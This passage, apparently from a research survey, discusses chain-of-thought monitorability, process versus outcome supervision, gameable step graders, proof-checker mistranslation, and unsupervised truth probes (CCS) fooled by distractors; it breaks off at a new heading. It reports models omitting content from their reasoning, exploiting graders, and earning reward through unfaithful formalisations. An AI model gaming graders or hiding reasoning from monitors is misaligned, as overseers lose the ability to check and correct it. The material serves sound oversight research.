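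In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their chains of thought, which it considered good news for monitoring. In two families of open-weight models, this control decreased quickly with more training after pretraining. By November, OpenAI had reported less favourable findings. It found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase this control, and that models reason better without writing when their base model predicts text more accurately and after some architectural changes. The two reports' findings on later training seem to conflict, possibly because its effect differs between models and methods.

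OpenAI's own evaluations also show a decline. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehavior than those of earlier models.

AISI found a similar trend in its pre-release tests of frontier models. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) set out how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, as 凤凰网科技 reports, though they had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI had explicitly told the models to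 leave this content out, so the result does not show how often they do so in ordinary use.

These measurements mostly concern faithfulness and how much reasoning a model writes down. A model could write less, or leave out an important reason, and still use every word in its ordinary sense, so the decline in monitorability is not evidence that meanings have shifted. But it leaves overseers less text in which to notice a shift.

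### What holds words to their meanings

Pretraining ties a language model's words strongly to their usual meanings, because human writing, like the captions that train image models, uses common words in too many contexts for most alternative meanings to fit. This tie persists after pretraining because the same network reads users' questions and writes answers for them. If the model swapped "pedestrian" and "red light" only in its chain of thought, it would have to translate the question into its swapped terms and then translate the answer back. A model seems unlikely to develop such a wholesale private code by accident.

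Tool calls also help fix the meanings of file names and commands, and probably of much of the vocabulary around them. Kambhampati and colleagues exempt tool calls from their criticism because an external program has to be able to interpret the commands a model sends it. A coding agent that used the wrong name for a file would get an error message.

Outcome training does not directly weaken either anchor, but it doesn't maintain the meaning of every word. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a common form of reinforcement learning that divides the reward for a final answer equally among all the tokens before it. If a correct response happens to include a stray "illusions", training makes that word more likely too. Such accidents should roughly cancel out over many samples, but the reward for the answer will not pull the word back to its old use. Developers can add a penalty for moving away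 from the starting model, which does pull the word back but also limits changes they want.

A language model also learns to write its words and to use them at the same time, so the two can change together, as concepts and rules do in joint reasoning shortcuts. For example, the model could come to write "verified" about claims it has only reread while learning to give the word less weight, and its answers would remain as good as before. A faulty reward could speed this up. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies such rewards as one cause of lost monitorability, along with others such as training against a monitor and accidentally grading the chain of thought. If developers then train new models on text from old ones, the new models could learn the altered usage from the start.

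A word is probably better grounded the more often something outside the chain of thought tests its use. Roger's result suggests that mathematical terms were well grounded in at least one model. In a coding agent, an overseer can compare the statement "I ran the tests" with the log of commands. No such log exists for "this is safe" or "the user would want this", and an overseer looking for an intent to misbehave depends heavily on phrases like these.

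## Grading the steps instead of the answer

Concept labels removed every shortcut from the driving task because they trained the extractor directly on what each frame contained. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is process supervision, which grades each reasoning step. Whether this ties the model's words to their usual meanings depends on what the grader compares each step with. A grader who reads only the earlier steps can tell whether the reasoning is consistent, but would have to see the street to tell whether "red light" means a red light.

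### What the early experiments measured

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a natural-language task in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. For outcome supervision, they gave the model five worked examples, let it write many solutions, and trained it on those that reached the right answer. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. Human annotators then looked for wrong steps in each model's solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly.

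Some of the tests also used a reward model, a model trained to score outputs, to choose among 96 solutions to each problem. The other tests used the most common answer.

| Training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
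| Human-written steps | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Both kinds of training produced about equally good answers, but the steps were worse when training graded only the answers. The step figures are noisy. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both annotators marked it, and 31.7% if one annotator was enough.

In one problem, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly calculated that he uses six a day, then wrote that there are two days in a day, multiplied six by two and gave the right answer, 12. Uesato and colleagues, who picked this example because it was so bad, comment that training on final answers does not require the steps to be correct under the ordinary meanings of English words.

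The reward models in the table learned only from whether final answers were right, yet they also improved the steps. Their predictions agreed with human labels for the steps 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels they had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that these models found it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. Under the stop rule, wrong steps often lead to right answers.

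In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether labels on each step produce a better reward model than labels on final answers. People marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, giving about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. The reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the product of these probabilities was the solution's score. When the model ranked many solutions generated by a model based on GPT-4, the top-ranked solution had the correct answer for 78.2% of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

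On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the same reward model chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time. A reward model trained on final answers was right 63.8% of the time, and a majority vote 61.3%. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, but training on step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

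These results are stronger evidence about accuracy than about misgrounded concepts. Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions by their final answers, so they did not measure how many correct answers rested on wrong steps. They also deliberately showed labellers convincing solutions with wrong answers, because these were the most useful for improving the reward model. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer. A reasoning shortcut gives the right answer, so labellers would seldom see one among examples chosen this way.

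### Why most training still grades answers

Step-level reward models became a large research field, but they did not replace outcome supervision. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* that reward models which judge only final answers still dominate. According to *Recycling Failures* (2026), step-level reward models are normally used to rank finished solutions, as Lightman and colleagues did, rather than to train the model that writes them.

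Step grading appears uncommon in the published recipes of leading open-weight models. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers tried a step-level reward model but abandoned it because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning, it was hard to establish whether a step was correct, and the model being trained learned to exploit the grader. They used fixed rules to reward correct answers to reasoning problems instead. *What Broke & Why* (2026) summarises the recipes for R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 as alternating rounds of imitation and reinforcement learning, with tasks whose answers a program can verify. For its V4 models, DeepSeek trained specialists by imitation and GRPO, then combined them into one model. The leading closed labs publish much less about their training, so step grading may be more common there than the open recipes suggest.

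The cost of labeling steps is another obstacle. *LeanPRM* (2026) explains that step labels mostly come from human annotators or from the outcomes of sampled continuations. Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method, uses continuations. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score depends on how often the completions reach the right answer.

This replaces human labels with much weaker ones. Suppose the red-for-both driving model sees a pedestrian and writes "there is a red light". Every completion from that step ends in "stop", which is correct, so the step gets full marks. These labels can locate a step that makes the answer wrong, but they mark a misreading as a good step if it doesn't change the answer.

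### Valid steps and true steps

A grader can make two checks on a step. A validity check tests whether the step follows from the steps before it. An input check tests whether the step is true of the picture, document or problem the model received.

As before, f*(x) stands for the concepts that frame x really contains, c for the concepts the model reports, and β for the rule that turns concepts into an answer y. The validity check accepts the model's reasoning if y = β(c). Suppose the stop rule is applied to a frame containing a pedestrian. The correct model writes "pedestrian, therefore stop", the red-for-both model writes "red light, therefore stop", and both pass. All 27 optimal remappings pass, because the inference layer always computes y from c using β. The validity check therefore adds no information about what the concepts mean.

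The input check compares c with f*(x). It removes more shortcuts if the grader looks for omissions as well as false claims.

| What the grader requires, in all four kinds of frame | Remappings accepted | Shortcuts among them |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 27 | 26 |
| Right answer that follows from the reported concepts | 27 | 26 |
| Right answer, and every reported concept is present | 3 | 2 |
| Right answer, and the report is true and complete | 1 | 0 |

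The two shortcuts in the third row differ from the correct model only when a frame shows both a pedestrian and a red light. One reports only the pedestrian and the other only the red light. Neither report is false, but the shortcut that leaves out the pedestrian would still be dangerous in the ambulance that ignores red lights in an emergency.

So process supervision can substitute for concept supervision, but only if it includes an input check. The validity check catches reasoning errors, since a language model, unlike a neuro-symbolic model, can misapply its rules.

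Some existing graders can make both checks because they are given the question as well as the steps. The grader in *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) estimates whether each step contains an error, given the question and all the steps so far. The grading prompt in *Hard2Verify* (2025) requires each step to be correct and consistent with both the earlier steps and the problem. The distinction matters less in text-only mathematics, where the grader usually has the whole problem. Uesato and colleagues' annotators had it, as did the program that checked the iGSM traces.

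Grading the steps matters more when a model gets its facts from an outside source. *PRO-Step* (2026) covers models that search a collection of documents as they reason. Its grader assesses whether each step is logically valid and, separately, whether the retrieved passages support it. *PRO-Step* presents the lack of such grading as a gap in earlier work, which had concentrated on formal reasoning.

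### A grader that looks at the picture

*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces Perceval, a grader that performs the input check on images. Given an image, a question and a model's response, Perceval picks out the response's claims about the image, compares each with what the image shows, and returns the exact phrases that are wrong. It learned to do this from examples annotated by a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

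During training, Perceval changes the advantage of the words it marks as wrong. In GRPO, every word in a response normally has the same advantage, A. For a marked word, Min and colleagues use

A′ = A − α|A|

with α set to 0.1. PEARL's multiplier, by contrast, is the same for every response to a question.

Min and colleagues trained models with about three billion and seven billion parameters. V* tests whether a model can find small objects in large pictures, BLINK tests basic visual skills, and MathVision contains competition problems with diagrams. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

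| Model and training | V* | BLINK | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 60.7 | 46.9 | 21.4 |
| 3B, GRPO | 80.1 | 49.1 | 23.4 |
| 3B, GRPO with Perceval | 83.3 | 48.8 | 26.3 |
| 7B, before training | 62.3 | 48.6 | 27.0 |
| 7B, GRPO | 84.3 | 53.6 | 28.0 |
| 7B, GRPO with Perceval | 86.4 | 54.5 | 30.9 |

The gains are modest. V* has only 191 questions, so Perceval's advantage over plain GRPO is six questions for the smaller model and four for the larger. The larger model also lost 0.7 points on a chart-question benchmark. The improvement on MathVision is more interesting, because Perceval graded only the perception tasks in training, and the mathematics tasks used plain GRPO. Min and colleagues attribute the improvement to better reading of the diagrams.

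They did not report how often correct answers rested on misreadings before and after training, which is the figure most relevant to reasoning shortcuts. Judging by the formula, Perceval may have little effect on these shortcuts. In the earlier example of five responses, each of the two right ones had an advantage of about +1.2. With Perceval, a misreading in one of them would get +1.08 instead, so training would still reinforce it, only slightly less than an accurate reading.

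If all five responses are right and the reward depends only on the answer, every advantage is zero, and so is the penalty, however badly the responses describe the picture. A model that had fully learned a reasoning shortcut would therefore receive no penalty on familiar questions. Perceval would mark its misreadings, but the marks would not affect training. A larger α would not help, since it would still multiply zero. Raising α to 0.3 also reduced the smaller model's V* score to 78.5. Min and colleagues think the larger penalty fell too heavily on harmless words inside the marked phrases. A penalty that did not depend on the answer's advantage would still apply when every response is right, but Min and colleagues did not test one.

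Perceval can also intervene while a model is answering. It cuts the response off just before the first false claim and lets the model continue, repeating this until it finds no more errors or reaches a limit. With a limit of 16 rounds, this raised the smaller model's V* score to 89.5, compared with 85.9 for a majority vote over 16 answers. The procedure needs no reward, so it can correct a misreading even when the answer would have been right anyway.

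### Proof checkers and the statements they check

A proof checker such as Lean tests validity as strictly as possible, accepting a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms and earlier results. If it accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. But mathematicians and engineers usually begin with a question in ordinary language, and someone has to translate it into the formal statement. The checker has no access to the original question, so it cannot check whether the translation is right.

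Suppose a bank wants a proof that its software never lets an account go below zero. The translator represents the balance as a natural number, meaning 0, 1, 2 and so on. In Lean, subtracting 50 from 30 in the natural numbers gives 0, because there are no negative ones. So the formal balance can never go below zero, whatever the customer withdraws, and the proof takes one line. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show whether the bank's real accounts can be overdrawn. The driving model's safety proof was empty in the same way.

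In this arrangement, the translation serves as the concept extractor and the checker as the inference layer. Whether a mistranslation counts as a reasoning shortcut depends on who wrote the statement and what training rewarded.

It comes closest when a model writes both the statement and the proof and earns a reward whenever the checker accepts. The reward doesn't depend on the original question, so a faithful translation and an unfaithful one earn the same if the model can prove both, and the unfaithful one earns more if it is easier to prove. Training then favors the wrong meaning, as it did when the CLUTRR program was faulty.

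If a person wrote the wrong statement and the model proved it, the model did what it was asked and the mistake is in the specification. A model that accidentally mistranslates one question, with no reward for doing so, has made an ordinary error. If people set the formal statements before training, the model cannot get more reward by changing what they mean.

The remedy is to check the formal statement against the question. A person who understands both languages can do this without reading the proof, which may be thousands of times longer. But they have to read the definitions that the statement uses, because a misleading definition can hide the same mistake.

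*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes recent work that uses formal tools instead of human annotation to train models that check individual steps. Where this requires translating each step into formal language, a translation error can give the model a wrong label to learn from.

### When the grader is wrong too

The input check assumes that the grader reads the input correctly. If the grader also classifies every pedestrian as a red light, it will approve when the driving model reports a pedestrian as a red light, and mark down a model that correctly reports the pedestrian. Its approval would then be evidence that it shares the driving model's error, and training models on its grades would spread that error.

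This is a practical concern because developers often build the grader from the same base model as the model it grades. Perceval and the models it trained all started from Qwen2.5-VL. Gemini's annotations probably corrected some of their shared errors, but not the ones Gemini also makes. According to the blog post *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 acts as its own reward model on tasks that are hard to verify, so the grader and the model are the same network on those tasks.

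Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with proofs in ordinary language in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. When their model wrote and assessed a proof in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. They then also rewarded the model for assessing its own proofs accurately, as judged by the verifier.

Initially, the verifier read a proof, listed any faults and gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and its reward depended on how close this score was to an expert's. For a flawed proof, it could earn the full reward by giving the right score even if it invented the faults. This is the same weakness as in outcome supervision, with the score as the answer and the list of faults as the reasoning.

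Shao and colleagues had experts rate the verifier's lists of faults, then trained another model on those ratings to check whether the faults were real. Adding this model's assessment to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the lists from 0.85 to 0.96. The accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same, so anyone tracking only that accuracy would have missed both the problem and the improvement. The quality figures may be somewhat too high, because they come from the same checking model that supplied part of the reward.

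With a large amount of computing, the resulting system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, as graded by human experts. Its published recipe rewards reasoning and not only answers, although it scores each proof as a whole instead of grading every step.

A grader can also reward the appearance of good reasoning. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes training a language model against a step-level reward model. Adding up the rewards for the steps encouraged the model to write more steps of thinking and fewer that solved the problem. When the reward was calculated another way, the model learned to put everything into one very long step, which left the grader with no separate steps to assess.

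*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a similar failure in models that edit video. The reward for good steps kept rising, but after 30 updates the reward for the finished edit began to fall. The model may have inspected and reflected so much that it ran out of turns to complete the task. The researchers reduced the problem by phasing out the step reward between updates 20 and 30.

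In the video case, the falling outcome reward alerted the researchers to a problem, but a misgrounded concept that leaves the answers right doesn't lower that reward. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* argues that learned step graders bring back the risk of gaming that programmed checks had removed from answer grading, and that programmed checks are preferable for steps too. Programmed checks are harder to game, but they can cover only the properties that someone has been able to specify.

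### Whether small steps are easier to judge

Human graders also have limits. Uesato and colleagues note that an engineer can grade a computer chip's layout by its area and power consumption, but grading each design decision takes detailed expert knowledge. If a capable model makes good decisions for reasons that no expert understands, graders using process supervision will either penalise those decisions or approve them without understanding them.

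The usual reply is that a single step is easier to judge than a whole solution. Someone who could never have found a proof can often follow it line by line. Shao and colleagues similarly found, when they automated their labels, that confirming a fault someone has named is easier than finding one. In their last two rounds of training, they replaced human annotation entirely with many automatic reviews of each proof, and the resulting labels agreed well with experts in quality checks.

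*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) takes this approach further. It instructs a model to split a research-level proof into the smallest possible deductions and treat each as open by default. The model may mark a step as verified only if everything the step relies on is stated exactly and has a proof or a precise source, and as flawed only if it can identify a specific flaw.

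Splitting the reasoning into steps works well for checking validity because a small deduction depends on only a few earlier statements. The number of steps still matters, because if each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all are correct is only about 37%.

Splitting a step helps the input check only when it leads to something the grader can observe. "The road ahead is safe" can become "there is no pedestrian on the crossing" and "the light is green", and anyone who can see the street can judge both. A coding agent's "the user would want this" may split into claims about what the user said, which a grader can look up, and a claim about what the user would think of a situation they never considered. That last claim is already a small step, and splitting it further would not give the grader anything to compare it with.

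## A truth probe trained only on consistency between a statement and its negation

A step grader can't catch a false claim if it has nothing to compare the claim with. In such cases, some researchers look instead at the language model's internal activity, which may separate true statements from false ones even when its written answers don't. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a small probe without labels, using only the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

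Burns and colleagues worried that training can reward falsehoods. A model that imitates people may repeat their misconceptions, and a model that learns from people's ratings may write errors the raters can't detect. If such a model still represents the truth internally, a probe that found it would help overseers with questions they can't answer themselves. The probe is in effect a concept extractor for one concept, "true", trained with a rule of logic instead of labels.

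### How the method works

CCS starts with a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The language model reads both texts, and CCS records the model's activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces, at the end of each text. The two sets of activations differ partly because the texts end in different words and partly because one text is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the endings, CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts.

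The probe takes a weighted sum of these normalised activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the text is true. Let p⁺ be this number for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the number for the "No" text. The loss for each question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The loss has a consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and a confidence term, which is zero when at least one of them is zero. If the probe outputs p⁺ = 0.9 for the statement and p⁻ = 0.2 for its negation, the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. Training changes the probe's weights but not the language model's. To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 here, and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

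The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true", since a fully confident probe that labels every true statement false and every false statement true scores just as well as one that labels them all correctly. Burns and colleagues therefore reported the more accurate of the two readings.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) on ten datasets and six models, but left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. CCS also stayed accurate when the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect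 on the model's own accuracy, so the unusual format, rather than the wrong answers, may have caused the fall.

Later methods have surpassed these results. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses consistency to label data with the whole model, and reports 77% on mathematics problems and 91% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It reports 67% and 63% for CCS on the same tests, even with the best layer.

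### Empty ways to satisfy a rule

A network can satisfy a logical rule without learning anything from it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, give the example of a digit classifier trained without labelled 6s. Its developers instead supply the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so the network can satisfy the rule without learning anything about 6s by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9.

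*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* reports how often this happens. All figures are percentages.

| System | Accuracy on all digits | Upside-down 6s not read as 9s | 6s recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no rule | 88.4 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 87.2 | 93.7 | 0.0 |
| Semantic Loss | 76.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0 | 35.0 | 97.7 |

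DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss obeyed the rule almost perfectly but never recognised a 6. DeepStochLog, another neuro-symbolic system, read most upside-down 6s as 9s and used the rule as its developers intended. Li and colleagues' remedy gives each image adjustable weights for the two ways of satisfying the rule, "not P" and "Q". They report 98.8% accuracy with it, but in the later comparison their method recognised no 6s either.

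CCS has empty solutions too, and different parts of the method block them:

| What the probe does | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never commits itself | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | Confidence term |
| Denies every statement | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Consistency term |
| Answers "yes" to every question | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Subtracting the averages |

The uncommitted probe is the closest counterpart to the digit network. It satisfies the consistency rule perfectly but carries no information, and the confidence term gives it a loss of 0.25. The probe that always answers "yes" has zero loss, so only the normalisation step discourages it, by removing most of the difference between the endings.

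### A probe for the letter A

Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a language model other than truth would satisfy these consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them. Let h be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it does not, and let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then:

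- The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.
- The confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

The loss is zero, the lowest possible, and the probe answers "yes" exactly when the question has the property. Suppose the property is that the question begins with the letter A:

| Question | Right answer | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
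| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is grass green? | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is grass purple? | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

This probe has zero loss, the lowest possible, but does no better than guessing. Every other pattern of answers to the four questions also has zero loss, so 16 patterns tie and only one is correct. With 20 questions, more than a million patterns tie.

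Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem to cover real probes, whose outputs never quite reach 0 or 1. For any probe and any chosen set of answers, there is another probe with the same loss that gives those answers. It is constructed by replacing each of the two outputs with one minus its value wherever the original probe's answer differs from the chosen one. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from "yes" to "no" but leaves the consistency term at 0.01.

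The confidence term needs a small correction for this to work. The original term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, so it falls from 0.04 to 0.01 in this example. Farquhar and colleagues instead use the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.1 both before and after the change.

The theorems show only that such probes exist. A probe that takes a weighted sum of activations may be unable to compute a given property, and even if some set of weights would compute it, training may not find them.

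### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the text to see what training finds. They used the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla and two versions of the 11-billion-parameter T5, one of them further trained to follow instructions. For each test they trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting weights.

One task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When the researchers ended each text with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, the Chinchilla probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

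The researchers then used a more realistic distraction, the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice, which they also chose at random for each review. Most probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla and the ordinary T5, but the researchers repeated it several times for the instruction-trained T5. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have checked only whether Alice's word, "positive" or "negative", matched the last word of the text, without representing her beliefs.

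In another test, the prompt showed Alice identifying the topics of texts correctly, except that she refused to say "company" because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't give her answer to the question being tested. On new texts about companies, almost half of the Chinchilla CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. The instruction-trained T5 didn't show this effect.

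Probes trained on labels worked well throughout, so the activations contained the information about the right answers, but nothing in the unlabelled training favoured that information.

### Why prominent features win

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method with no consistency loss, which finds the direction in which the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations vary most. It was almost as accurate as CCS, scoring 70.1% against 71.2%.

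Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain the connection. Let X and Y be the positions of a question's normalised "Yes" and "No" activations along some direction. Their averages are zero, so

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The sum E[X²] + E[Y²] is large when X and Y are far from zero, which makes the probe confident. The term −2E[XY] is large when X and Y have opposite signs, which makes the probe consistent. A direction with high variance therefore tends to have a low CCS loss, whatever it represents.

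"Banana" can affect this variance even though the word appears in both versions of a text and should cancel out. Laurito and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model has a separate direction for a combination of features, such as "Banana with *positive*, or Shed with *negative*". Changing the answer reverses that combination, so a probe for it is as consistent as a probe for truth.

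*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) tested what each part of the loss contributes by training probes on Llama-2-7B with one part removed. The figures are average accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Full loss | Confidence term only | Consistency term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Locations of cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
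| Film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

The confidence term accounted for most of the probe's success. It excluded the uncommitted probe, but it must also have helped in another way, because the consistency term alone still did badly when Schouten and Bloem excluded that solution by other means. They found that the confidence term also pushes the probe towards high-variance directions. These directions happened to separate true from false on the datasets in the table, but the term would push the probe just as much towards any other prominent feature.

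On COPA, a set of questions about likely causes and effects, the most prominent direction separated pleasant answers from unpleasant ones, even though no one had deliberately added a distraction. The second most prominent direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, CCS scored between 49% and 90% depending only on its random starting weights.

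### Repairs

Laurito and colleagues' fix, cluster normalization, removes prominent distractions before training. It averages the "Yes" and "No" activations for each question, groups questions with similar averages, and normalizes the activations within each group. If the groups are the "Banana" texts and the "Shed" texts, all the "Banana" texts that end in "positive" share the same misleading signal, and subtracting their average removes it. The truth signal remains because some of those texts are true and others are false.

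On film reviews with the model Mistral-7B, this recovered much of the lost accuracy (in percent):

| Distraction | CCS | CCS with cluster normalization | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | 56 | 77 | 85 |

Cluster normalization assumes that a question's averaged activations carry no information about the right answer. If it grouped positive reviews separately from negative ones, every text ending in "positive" in the first group would be true, and subtracting their average would remove the truth signal too. The method also didn't help with differences in prompt wording. On a set of true and false claims, CCS with cluster normalization scored 65% with a plain prompt and 76% with one that attributed the answers to a careful professor, almost the same as without normalization.

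Laurito and colleagues also found that distractions had a weaker effect than Farquhar and colleagues had found. Alice's opinion misled few of the probes on Mistral-7B, though it often misled probes on other models. The result of the test with company topics did not replicate on any of the three models they tried.

More recently, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, along with a professor's answer that matched one of the two at random. Most of the methods they tested, including CCS, lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy, and the proposed repair, cluster normalization, made no appreciable difference. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points and a change of tense by less than two, which fits the idea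 that these methods pick up whichever feature is most prominent.

Another test used politicians' statements that people had labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method produced labels that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. The exceptions combined many probes based on high-variance directions, but combining probes didn't reliably solve the problem on other tasks.

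Schouten and Bloem offer a way to detect ambiguity in the data, but not to resolve it. Their version of CCS ranks directions by how strongly they contrast the "Yes" and "No" texts. If several directions score highly, as on COPA, the data contain more than one candidate for "truth". This check needs no labels, but even if only one direction scores highly, it could still represent the wrong feature.

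### What labels add

Labels make a probe more reliable, but the choice of labelled examples matters. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on labelled statements comparing the sizes of two numbers. These probes were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while a classifier that used only the wording scored 49%. Something in the models' activations therefore distinguished true from false across very different subjects.

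A probe trained only on "larger than" statements for a 13-billion-parameter model was right on 7% of "smaller than" statements. A probe trained the same way for a 70-billion-parameter model was right on 55%. A probe that detected whether the first number was larger would fit the training labels perfectly and get every "smaller than" statement wrong. Training on both kinds of statement excludes this shortcut, much as the emergency rule excluded most of the driving model's shortcuts.

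The layer a probe reads matters as well. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain factual statements reversed true and false on negated statements when they read layers 4 to 10, but not when they read the middle layers.

Canavan and colleagues also trained a probe on labelled "larger than" statements, hoping it would learn about truth in general from an easy task. On the politicians' statements, this probe also tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy.

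### Compared with the driving model

Marconato and colleagues' non-identifiability proof for neuro-symbolic models has the same structure as Farquhar and colleagues' theorems. In both, wrong solutions satisfy the constraint exactly as well as the right one, so something else determines which one training finds. For the driving model, this is how easily the network learns each concept, and for CCS it is largely how prominent each direction in the activations is.

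But the CCS constraint is much looser. There are 256 ways to remap the four combinations of pedestrian and red light, and the right answers rule out all but 27. For four questions there are 16 sets of definite answers, and CCS rules out none, because it links each question only to its own negation. Limiting the probe to a weighted sum of the activations excludes some solutions, but often not on the training data. Schouten and Bloem note that there can easily be fewer training examples than activation dimensions, and a weighted sum can then fit almost any set of answers.

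Another difference is that the driving model answers correctly despite its shortcuts, whereas the "Banana" probe answers badly, which anyone with an answer key would notice. But CCS is meant for questions to which nobody has a key, and Canavan and colleagues warn that in such cases a failure could stay hidden until it caused serious harm.

CCS also differs from the driving model in that the misgrounded concept belongs to the overseer's probe rather than to the system that makes the decisions. The language model may represent truth well while the probe detects something else.

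Developers could tighten the constraint by linking related questions. For example, if Paris is in France and France is in Europe, then Paris must be in Europe. Farquhar and colleagues expect such rules to eliminate crude distractions like "Banana" but not the beliefs of people whom the model can simulate. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous individuals believe helps a language model predict what people write. If Alice held a false but coherent set of beliefs, a probe for them would pass every test of logical consistency that a probe for the truth could pass.

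## Training a language model on its own coherent labels

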